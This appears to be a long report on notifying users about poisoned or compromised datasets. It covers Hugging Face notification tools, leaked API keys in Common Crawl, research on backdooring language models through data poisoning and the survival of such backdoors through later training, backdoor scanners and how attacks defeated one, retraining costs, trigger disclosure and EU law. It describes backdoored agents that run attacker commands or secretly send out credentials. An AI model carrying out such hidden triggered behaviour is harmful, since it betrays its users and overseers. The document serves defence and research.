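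Organisations on a paid plan can see daily download counts for each dataset they publish, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. If planted pictures were in a dataset from 3 to 10 March, its maintainer could use these counts to estimate how many downloads included them. Customers on the Enterprise Plus plan can also buy a log of individual requests. Each line gives the time, dataset, country, and region or city, along with a hash of the user's account or, if they weren't logged in, of their internet address. The publisher can't turn either hash back into a name.

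A publisher could still use such a log to check whether a warning was working. The hashes let it count unique downloaders, so it should also be able to count how many people who downloaded the bad version came back for the corrected one. If 900 out of 1,000 never did, the notice would probably have failed, but the publisher couldn't write to the 900. Hugging Face might be able to write to those who had logged in, since it needs their account IDs to compute the hashes, but that would depend on how long it keeps a record linking each account to the dataset.

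A company that hears of a compromised dataset also needs to know whether any of its staff downloaded it. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows administrators how much data each member downloaded and when they last did so, but not which datasets or versions. Hugging Face keeps these bandwidth records for 90 days. NudeNet had been online for about six years when the Canadian centre reported the illegal images, so even a 90-day record that listed datasets would have missed most of the people who had it.

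### Gated datasets

A maintainer can put a dataset behind a gate to learn who has it. *Hugging Face Gated Datasets* (datalicenses.pages.dev) describes how maintainers can ask for contact details and approve access requests automatically or one by one. Hugging Face also lets people put a whole collection behind one gate. The owner of a gated collection can see every user with access, download a report and withdraw anyone's access at any time, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

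The list of users is most useful for sending a warning. It may include people who never downloaded anything, but they can ignore the email.

A maintainer who has only usernames could mention those users in a discussion on the site. By default, they would get an alert even if they had muted the dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Notifications*. But naming everyone in a public discussion would reveal who had requested the data, which could embarrass people who had asked for a collection of nude photographs. Email is better if the maintainer has the addresses.

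Even a complete list covers only people who got the dataset through the host's access gate. LAION gates Re-LAION-5B, for example, but has no record of people who get the data from someone else's copy. A list of people registered with Duke would probably have left out most later users of DukeMTMC, because they relied on derivatives.

### Notices that users have to request

Users can watch an ungated dataset to get an email whenever someone starts a discussion or proposes a change. They can also create a webhook, which automatically sends a message to their own software when a dataset changes, as Hugging Face's *Webhooks* explains. A company could use one to pause training until somebody has checked the change.

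Both tools help only people who set them up before the warning. Downloading a dataset doesn't sign anyone up for alerts, and people who watch it get the same kind of alert for a beginner's question as for a report of a planted picture. After 30 trivial emails, some will mute the dataset. Hugging Face could make watching more useful by letting people choose to get alerts only about faults.

Public discussions can also cause harm. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a dataset through the menu on its page opens a public discussion containing the report. This works well for a wrong label, because other users can see the report immediately, but it is a bad way to report an expired domain or a link to illegal images, because attackers and people looking for the images can see it too. The company has an email address for security concerns, which is safer for reporting an unexploited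 weakness.

Hugging Face's staff sometimes tell an owner about a problem by commenting on the content's page. In *🚩 Report*, a staff member, no-mad, commented to tell an app's owner that the company had flagged the app after a private report. The owner could still edit the app and ask for it to be reinstated. People who had used the app would have seen the comment only if they returned to the page.

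If Hugging Face disables a dataset, visitors may see the notice *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, which gives a short reason and links to the dataset card, the description that accompanies the data. This is better than Kaggle's 404 error, but the notice has no advice for people who already have copies. It should tell them whether to delete the data, replace it or wait for more information.

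Copies elsewhere on the site need the same notice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a website where users can enter the cryptographic hash of a model deleted from Civitai and get links to copies on Hugging Face. A host could use the same method to find exact copies of a compromised dataset's files and put a warning on each copy's page.

### Pinned versions and saved copies

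Hugging Face's *Downloading datasets* shows how to copy a dataset to a computer with one command. A training program can then read the saved files without contacting the host again, so it will keep using them after the maintainer corrects or withdraws the dataset. If a laboratory keeps the files on a shared disk, some people training on them may never have visited the dataset's page.

Developers who download the data afresh each time can still get an old version if they have pinned it, which means their program requests that exact version by its identifier. Researchers pin versions so that others can repeat their experiments. Pinning also protects them if someone tampers with the dataset later, but it prevents them from receiving corrections.

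Suppose version 1 contains 200 planted pictures and the maintainer removes them in version 2. A program pinned to version 1 will keep downloading the planted pictures as long as the host offers them. If the host deletes version 1, the program will fail, which gives its developer a reason to find out what happened. But deletion prevents researchers from studying the attack or checking which models it affected. The host could instead restrict access to version 1 and make the download software display the reason when a program requests that version. Neither measure would reach people who already have the files, so the maintainer would still need a way to contact them.

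### How Hugging Face warned users about its own security

On 16 July 2026, within days of detecting an intrusion into its own systems, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, and promised to contact anyone affected directly. It advised all users to replace their access tokens, which are codes that let a program use someone's account, and to review recent activity.

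Publishing before the investigation was complete made sense because replacing a token is quick and does little harm if it proves unnecessary. A maintainer who suspects poisoning could also start with a small request, such as asking developers to delay a training run for a few days. Asking them to retrain a finished model would require much stronger evidence.

The statement about tampering was useful but provisional, because finding no evidence of a change does not prove that every file is unchanged. Developers who had saved a dataset's hashes before July could check for themselves whether its files had changed.

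Hugging Face published a fuller report on 27 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the report identified five customer datasets among the material accessed. The company later corrected its description of those datasets and, on 30 July, its account of other organisations' involvement. The post defends such changes if each is dated, because readers can then see what the company knew at the time.

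Forlini, however, writes that Hugging Face "quietly updated" its account on 29 July to clarify that another company's infrastructure was not compromised. Readers of the earlier version would have had to return to the page to learn of the change. One reader asked under the first notice whether there was a feed for future security incidents. A feed would also help with compromised datasets, particularly if it included corrections to earlier warnings.

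The company had used a similar mix of private and public notice two years earlier, in 2024, when it disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for sharing AI apps (Gülen, 2024, *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*). The intruders may have obtained some of the passwords and tokens stored there. Hugging Face cancelled the tokens it knew about, notified the people affected, and reported the incident to police and data protection authorities. It also advised everyone else to replace their tokens, but did not say how many people the breach might have affected, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

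In 2024 Hugging Face could write to the people affected because each token belonged to an account. If someone downloads an open dataset without logging in, the host has no account to contact, so that person would get only the public notice.

### Nearly 12,000 working keys in Common Crawl

Sometimes the people most at risk from a dataset have never downloaded it. Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked passwords, searched the December 2024 edition, which contains 2.67 billion pages. Leon (2025) reported in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* that the search found 11,908 passwords and API keys that still worked. An API key is a code that a program uses to access an online service. The researchers counted only passwords and keys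 that the service accepted when their software tried them.

The keys appeared on 2.76 million pages, because 63% of the keys were on more than one page. A single key appeared 57,029 times. Website developers had left the keys in the public code of their pages, and Common Crawl copied them when it copied the pages. Someone who found a key to an email service could use it to send fraudulent messages in the owner's name.

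Truffle Security usually tries to help the organisations whose keys it finds. This time it would have had to contact about 12,000 website owners, most of whom, Leon wrote, did not understand how their sites had been set up. The researchers would have had to explain to each owner what a key was and persuade them to replace it, and so many messages might have looked like spam. Instead, the researchers contacted the companies whose customers were most affected, and together they cancelled or replaced several thousand keys.

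This saved a lot of work. The researchers found 219 types of key, so contacting the issuer of every type would have meant roughly 219 conversations instead of 12,000. Mailchimp, an email marketing company, had issued nearly 1,500 of the keys, about an eighth of the total. An issuer also has its customers' contact details and can cancel a key even if the customer doesn't reply.

Cancelling a key makes it useless in every copy of the archive, including copies that nobody knows about. Warning everyone who had downloaded Common Crawl would have been harder and less effective, since some of them might have ignored the warning or used the keys.

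Several thousand keys had been cancelled by the time Truffle Security published its findings, but others may still have worked. Anyone could repeat the search with the company's free software, although it took 20 powerful servers. But keeping the study secret until every owner had responded would have offered limited protection, because attackers could already find these keys on the original websites.

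Leon suggests that such pages may also teach language models to write keys directly into code, where other people can find them. The study did not test this by training a model, and Leon acknowledges that other parts of training matter too. If the explanation is right, cancelling a key won't help, because a model can learn to do this just as well from a key that no longer works. Model developers would need to know about this problem, and the companies that issued the keys could do nothing about it.

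Leon argues that Common Crawl shouldn't have to remove the keys, since its purpose is to provide a copy of the public web. That is reasonable, but Common Crawl could still add a notice to the download page of each affected edition. Developers could then decide whether to filter out pages containing keys before training.

This kind of notice works only if an intermediary can remove the danger for other people. No company can cancel a photograph of a child's face or a backdoor the way Mailchimp can cancel a key, so someone has to reach the people who hold the data or the models trained on it.

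### Should people have to register?

Requiring registration before every download would give maintainers a list of people to warn. It would also allow shorter embargoes, because fewer people would miss an immediate warning.

A list of downloaders reveals what people are working on, and somebody could steal it. The breaches in 2024 and 2026 show that theft is a realistic risk even at a large host. Someone studying extremist posts or medical photographs may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

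Registration also makes automated work harder. In *Access to gated repositories*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, users discussed a rule that people could request access only through a web browser, and one had asked the company to let programs request it. Hugging Face has also objected to at least one gate. The page for a disabled dataset gave "not removing gating mechanism after multiple requests" as the reason the dataset was removed.

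Another drawback of manual approval is that a maintainer can use it to keep critics out. On Hugging Face, a user whose request has been rejected can't apply again. Outsiders should be able to search datasets for faults without anyone's approval, as Truffle Security did with Common Crawl. Strict gates could also encourage people to use unofficial copies, and the maintainer would have no way to reach those users.

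Compulsory registration is therefore easiest to justify for sensitive data, such as medical photographs, where controlling access also protects the people in the pictures. For most open datasets, hosts should make registration optional. Downloaders could leave an email address to be used only for warnings about that dataset, and a program could include the address in its download request so that nobody has to open a browser. The host would forward the maintainer's warnings without revealing the addresses, and would delete an address whenever its owner asked.

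Many people wouldn't sign up for notices, and a thief could still steal the email addresses from the host. But a company about to spend millions on training would have a strong reason to sign up, and a student who wanted to stay anonymous could still download the data. Hugging Face already emails users about new discussions, so it could build much of this on its existing notification system.

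## Poison a model has already learned: testing, removal and the cost of retraining

Deleting the bad items from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from them. The model's owner has to work out whether it is dangerous, and many owners will hope that a few bad documents among billions of good ones made no difference.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that hope in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion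 tokens for the largest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. The poison was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. This behaviour does little harm, and the researchers could measure it without further training. They also tried giving the two smaller models half or double the usual amount of text, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

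Researchers tested each model on 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and scored how unpredictable its continuations were. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the score rose by more than 200 for models of every size. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, about 20 times as much, for the smallest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. One likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poison. By contrast, many similar images with correct labels outweigh an image with a random wrong label. Larger models can also learn from fewer examples.

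A maintainer therefore can't dismiss contamination just because it is a tiny percentage of a large dataset. If 0.001% of 100 million documents are planted, that is 1,000 documents, four times the 250 that worked in the experiment. Finding and deleting 700 of them would still leave 300. A derivative containing a random tenth of the original dataset would have about 100, which might be too few to work. A warning should give the number of planted items as well as the percentage, so that the makers of derivatives can estimate how many they have.

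The researchers found the same pattern in two smaller experiments. In one, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the second attack.

But 250 is not a general threshold for danger, because some behaviours may need more poison, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models. The experiment also stopped before post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into a chatbot or assistant.

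### Whether later training removes the poison

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put models of up to 7 billion parameters through both stages after poisoning 0.1% of their pre-training text. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect, making the model produce gibberish, repeat private instructions, or favour a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the text.

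Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text so that a trigger would make a model run an attacker's command, then trained the models to work as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. Their largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another.

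When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the second figure fell to 1.4%. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that a complicated behaviour takes more poison to teach than gibberish does. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the problem at the higher dose. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them and the clean one 58.3%.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training disabled a backdoor in models of three sizes. The researchers had planted it by poisoning about 22 of 4,500 fine-tuning examples (0.5%). Souly and colleagues found that the German-switching backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

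*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on clean data can strengthen a backdoor that had been almost inactive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training can't be relied on to clean a model, although some specialised methods have reduced backdoors without anyone knowing the trigger.

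If a model's owner has done a lot of clean training since using a compromised dataset, that training may have removed the poison, but the owner can't assume it has. To check directly, the owner needs to test the model with the trigger, which someone has to supply.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning would take much less computing than retraining if it worked. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which they trained to judge film reviews.

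No method dealt with every kind of poison as well as retraining did. The best results were against poison that only lowers a model's accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures out of 50,000, the image classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Training it further on the remaining clean pictures raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained from scratch. But further training usually failed to remove poison aimed at a few chosen pictures. Two other methods damaged the classifier so badly that it did no better than guessing.

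Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned items move a model's parameters further than ordinary items do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than a small compute budget allows. They also move the parameters in a different direction, so further training on clean items does little to reverse the change, just as walking north doesn't undo a walk east.

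Owners could also wrongly conclude that unlearning has worked. A common check is whether an outsider can still tell that an item was in the training data. Most of the methods did well on this check, but the researchers found traces of the poison with their own, more sensitive test.

Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) studied the more realistic case in which the owner knows only some of the poisoned items. Its method removed more of the poison than the one it built on, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

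Schoepf and Foster point out that retraining can fail when some of the poison hasn't been found, because whatever remains in the data teaches the new model the same trigger. An owner who retrains using an early, incomplete list of poisoned data may pay for a second poisoned model. A warning should therefore state whether the maintainer believes the list is complete and how they searched. While the search continues, owners should limit what the model can do and wait to retrain.

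### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

In February, Microsoft (2026) released research on a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's files without needing the trigger in advance. It relies on three signs. A trigger draws an unusual share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most affect the next word. Backdoored models also tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger, when prompted in the right way. Incomplete versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

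Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more trouble with varied behaviour such as writing insecure code. It needs the model's files, so a company that uses somebody else's model through an online service can't run it.

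A warning changes how much an owner should trust a clean scan. Suppose the scanner misses five backdoored models in 41, as in these tests, and never gives a false alarm. If the owner thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor before the scan, a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%. But if a warning that the model was trained on poisoned data has raised the owner's estimate to 50%, the same result lowers it only to about 11%. An 11% risk may be acceptable for a program that suggests recipes, but it is too high for one that can move money.

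Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It compares the model with the one it was fine-tuned from and with a few clean fine-tuned versions, then looks for a token whose effect has changed unusually. In two small models, it correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But Khilar also built attacks that defeated the method completely without weakening the backdoor.

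Those attackers controlled the training itself, which someone who only plants documents in a public dataset can't do, so the method may work better after a dataset poisoning than against a malicious model supplier. The same distinction applies to mathematical proofs that some backdoors are undetectable because, as Khilar explains, they assume that the attacker constructs the model's parameters. A bigger difficulty is that Khilar's method needs a trusted earlier model for comparison, and there may not be one if the poison was in the pre-training data.

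A search can also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeated an insult when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared in a particular format. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An owner who tried only those phrases might wrongly conclude that the alarm was false.

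### What retraining costs

The computing needed to train a language model is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

Training a model like the largest in the 250-document experiment, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, takes about 2 × 10²² operations. A reasonable working speed for Nvidia's H100, an older chip that many developers still rent, is 400 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take about 14,000 hours. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.4 million hours on the same chip.

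At $2 an hour, these runs would cost about $28,000 and $8.8 million. The price has since risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

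| Model | Chip-hours | At $2 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 14,000 | $28,000 | $39,000 | $50,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | $8.8 million | $12.0 million | $15.4 million |

A company with 10,000 chips could finish the larger run in about 18 days. Even unlearning, on the 10% budget that Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed, would cost about $1.2 million at the transaction price and might not work.

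These sums cover one successful pre-training run. They leave out failed runs, staff, the search for the remaining poison and post-training. The owner also has to test the new model from the beginning, since it won't behave exactly like the old one.

Retraining also creates costs for developers who built their own models on the original. If 1,000 developers had fine-tuned it and each spent $5,000 on repeating and testing that work, they would add $5 million to the $12 million bill. The model's owner, who decides whether to retrain it, doesn't pay these costs and may not know which developers do.

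Retraining costs much less if the owner used the compromised dataset only in the last tenth of pre-training and kept a saved copy of the model from just before. They could then repeat that tenth for about $1.2 million. This won't help if the poison was mixed throughout the training data. With 250 poisoned documents in random order, the first would appear, on average, 0.4% of the way through.

Poison in a fine-tuning dataset can be very cheap to deal with. By the same formula, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes one chip about 20 minutes and costs about $1. A developer who still has a clean starting model should redo the fine-tuning without the poisoned data. Whoever sends a warning should therefore ask developers at which stage they used the data, because retraining could cost one dollar or several million.

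### What owners can do without retraining

Owners who won't retrain still need the warning, because their other options depend on it too. The cheapest is to test the model with the trigger, which they can do without a search if the warning includes the phrase. Otherwise, finding it can be impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token phrases, and trying 1,000 per second would take nearly 4,000 years. Scanners and incomplete triggers can shorten the search.

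The test has to be large enough to find a weak backdoor. In the 2,500-document experiment by Hu and colleagues, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. An owner who tried ten prompts in the same way would have a 13% chance of seeing the backdoor. A 95% chance would require about 213 prompts, or roughly 6,800 responses. Generating these would cost very little compared with training, and a good warning would include a set of test prompts and the number of attempts to make.

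If the test finds a backdoor, further fine-tuning is worth trying. An owner who knows the trigger can train the model on new examples that pair it with normal answers. This seems more promising than training on clean examples alone, which does little to reverse the effect of poison, but the owner should test variations of the trigger afterwards in case the model has learned to ignore only one exact phrase. Another possibility is to turn off some of the internal features linked to the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suppressed a harmless language-switching backdoor this way in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It found the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so an owner would need to know the trigger to use this method.

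Filtering inputs is faster, since a company can block a phrase within hours, but it has to block more than the exact phrase. Microsoft found that a single token from the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor in some models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also do so.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that secretly sent out passwords and other credentials whenever the system date it received was in 2026, while giving the user the same answer as usual. Without a warning, nobody would think to filter out the date, but an owner who knew about the trigger could stop giving the agent the date, at least until they had a replacement. Other triggers, such as a kind of file name that people use every day, are too common to filter without breaking normal work.

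In that case the owner can restrict what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, asking a person to approve risky ones, and giving the agent as little access as possible. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger. They also slow people down, so a company is more likely to accept them for one model with a known fault than for every model it uses.

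The remaining option is to withdraw the model, which is the right choice if the model can do serious damage and its owner can neither test nor restrict it. Copies will stay in use, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the owner should state the reason for the withdrawal on the model's page. In some cases a regulator or court may order a company to delete a model, whatever the cost of replacing it.

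An owner who leaves the current model unchanged can still use the warning to keep the dataset out of the next one. A hospital whose software starts giving strange answers will also find the cause sooner if it knows that the supplier used poisoned data.

### Whether to publish the trigger

The trigger is the most useful detail a warning can contain, but also the most dangerous, because anyone who reads the warning can try it on models that nobody has fixed yet. Keeping the trigger secret doesn't protect these models from the original attacker, who already knows it.

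Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem with the 250-document result. It published because it considered poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and defenders can then inspect the dataset and the model. Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data. The argument for publishing is sound for a general finding about datasets that people can still check, but weaker for a specific trigger in models already in use, because the attacker can choose when to use the trigger and many owners may not know that they have anything to inspect.

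The harm from publishing a trigger phrase depends on what the phrase makes a model do. If it makes the model produce gibberish, someone could put it on a web page to disrupt models that read the page, which is a nuisance but rarely a disaster. If it makes a chatbot obey harmful requests, anyone who learns the phrase can misuse the chatbot immediately.

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied is unusual. It made the agent fetch and run a program from the attacker's web address, so a stranger with the trigger could set it off but couldn't choose the program. A hosting company or domain registrar might be able to shut down the address, which would disable the backdoor in every copy of the model. Whoever issues the warning should try to arrange the shutdown before doing so, and make sure nobody else can take over the address later.

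Releasing the trigger privately to developers gives them time to block it before outsiders try it. This works best with a small group. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the trigger, telling 20 companies gives an 18% chance of a leak, while telling 500 makes one almost certain. But a small group will leave out most of the people with affected models, and nobody could compile a full list because so many developers don't name their training data.

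Full publication reaches everyone who is paying attention, including students who fine-tuned a poisoned model and security researchers who could test hundreds of them. It is also fair to small developers, who would otherwise keep running a vulnerable model while larger competitors fixed theirs. But it makes owners who miss the notice easier targets.

One compromise is to publish the warning and withhold the trigger, but the trigger would be hard to keep secret. Developers need a list of the planted documents to clean their copies, and anyone with the dataset could use that list, even if it contained only hashes, to find the documents and the phrase they share. LAION hid its illegal links among millions of extra deletions, but this wouldn't hide a trigger, because a phrase that appears in 250 deleted documents and almost nowhere else would be easy to spot. Publishing half the trigger as a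 hint is no safer, because half may be enough to set off the backdoor. Once the warning is out, people can also run a scanner like Microsoft's to look for the trigger in any model whose files are public.

The trigger and the list of documents will therefore not stay secret for long after any useful public notice. The best use of that time is to send them privately to the developers whose models have the most users or can act on other people's computers. Large hosts should get them too, because they can test public models whose makers nobody can identify. Everyone else should hear at the same time which versions of the dataset are affected, what the backdoor does and how to restrict a model until more details come out.

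The private period should be long enough for these developers to test their models and set up filters, which should take days or perhaps a couple of weeks. The maintainer should then publish the trigger, the list and the test prompts together, but should do so immediately if the trigger has leaked or someone is already using it. The maintainer should not wait for every developer to retrain, because many never will.

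## What European and American law requires

A maintainer who discovers a backdoor may not be free to choose whom to tell first, because some European and American laws set deadlines for reporting faults to regulators, customers or the people whose data is involved. But legislators wrote most of these laws with companies and finished products in mind, so it is often unclear whether they apply to a free dataset.

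Suppose a German non-profit has published a free dataset of ten million documents through an American hosting site. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, a researcher tells the non-profit that someone has planted 250 documents in the dataset that give models a backdoor, and that the dataset also contains 3,000 hospital letters with patients' names. An American company has already trained a language model on the dataset. A French firm has built that model into recruitment software, which employers install on their own computers. If a job application contains the backdoor's trigger phrase, the software recommends the applicant.

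### Reporting a data breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, puts most duties on the "controller", which is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Here, the controller is the non-profit. Article 33 (GDPR.eu, *Art. 33 GDPR*) requires a controller to report a personal data breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The non-profit would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 December, and could send an incomplete report and add details later.

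Neither fault is automatically a breach. According to *Article 33 notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, a breach requires a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it.

The hospital letters are the clearer case. If the non-profit ran a filter to remove medical records and the filter failed, it accidentally disclosed the letters to everyone who downloaded the dataset. If it never tried to filter the documents, it could argue that no security measure failed, although it may well have broken other parts of the GDPR. That argument would exempt careless maintainers from a duty to notify that applies to careful ones. A regulator would probably reject the argument, because the GDPR also requires controllers to protect the data they hold.

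Whether the non-profit must report the planted documents under the GDPR depends partly on how the attacker got them into the dataset. If the attacker broke into the non-profit's account and rewrote documents about real people, that altered personal data, and the non-profit may have to report a breach. An attacker who instead put the documents on a website and waited for the non-profit to copy them didn't break through anyone's security. The GDPR doesn't apply to planted documents that mention no real people, however dangerous the backdoor is.

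Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide to these rules, distinguishes three levels of risk. At the lowest, the controller only has to record the breach, and at the next it must notify the authority. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay. A breach of hospital letters would probably be high-risk, so the non-profit would have to contact the 3,000 patients. If that would take disproportionate effort, perhaps because the letters contain no addresses, it must make a public announcement instead.

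If the host stores the dataset on the non-profit's behalf, it is probably a "processor", which must tell the non-profit about any breach without undue delay. But Articles 33 and 34 don't require the host or the non-profit to tell the American company, which has a copy of every letter and every planted document.

### Deleting personal data from other people's copies

Article 19 of the GDPR can also require the non-profit to notify people who have copies. If it deletes a patient's letter because the patient is entitled to have it erased, it must inform each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. There is no fixed deadline for this, but the non-profit normally has one month to tell the patient what it has done about a request.

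Whether the exception applies depends heavily on what records the non-profit keeps. If 400 people registered to download the dataset, one email would reach them all, and the non-profit could hardly call that disproportionate. Contacting every recipient would be impossible if anyone could download it anonymously. Article 19 therefore requires less of a maintainer who keeps no list of downloaders, which unfortunately gives maintainers a reason not to keep one.

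Article 17(2) applies when a controller has made personal data public and somebody asks for its erasure. The controller must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform others who are using the data that the person wants links and copies deleted. Those others could include the makers of derivatives, even if they got the data from somebody else's copy. The non-profit could search the hosting site for derivatives, write to their makers, and put a notice on its own page. It could refuse to delete the letter if deletion would seriously impair scientific research, but that would be hard to argue for one letter among ten million documents.

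In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar chain of copies in a case about telephone directories. A customer of another phone company had asked Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, to leave their details out of its directories. Proximus did so, but the customer's phone company later sent an update that put the details back. The court ruled that the Belgian data protection authority could require Proximus to pass on the customer's withdrawal of consent to the phone company that had supplied the details and to other directories that had received them from Proximus.

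A dataset can have the same problem, since a maintainer who deletes a letter may restore it by collecting the same websites again. The ruling suggests that a maintainer should pass erasure requests to the websites it collected from and to everyone who downloaded the dataset. However, Proximus knew which companies had its data, unlike most maintainers of open datasets.

A public list of the deleted letters would expose them, just as a public list of LAION's illegal links would have exposed the illegal material. It is safer for the non-profit to send the list privately or hide the letters among many other deletions.

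These duties concern the hospital letters. Articles 17 and 19 do not require the non-profit to mention the backdoor, but mentioning it in the same message would be sensible because the recipients will already be deleting documents.

### The AI Act and open datasets

The EU's AI Act regulates the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the full list of "operators": providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The non-profit is none of these, because it supplies neither an AI system nor a model. The Act defines training data, but it makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for that data's quality. The recruitment software will count as high-risk, so this responsibility will fall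 on the French firm.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering a dataset's maintainer. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must state what information the supplier will give the provider.

The article doesn't mention data, so it is unclear whether a dataset counts as a component. The European Commission's *Recital 103*, in the preamble to the Act, describes open-source AI components as covering "the software and data" of an AI system. This is a good argument for including datasets, although a recital only helps to interpret the law and can't create a duty. One could argue against including them because the French firm's software contains a model, while the documents stayed on the American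 company's computers.

Whether a free dataset counts as a component makes little difference to its maintainer. Article 25 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to the maintainer if the dataset isn't a component, and it exempts suppliers who release components to the public under a free and open-source licence. Recital 89 only encourages these suppliers to document their work, for example with data sheets.

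This exemption may not cover a component whose licence forbids commercial use, since such a licence is not normally considered open-source. Under Recital 103, it also doesn't cover a component that its supplier sells or otherwise makes money from. Making money can include using people's personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A maintainer who collects downloaders' email addresses to send security warnings probably keeps the exemption, but may lose it by also using the addresses for advertising.

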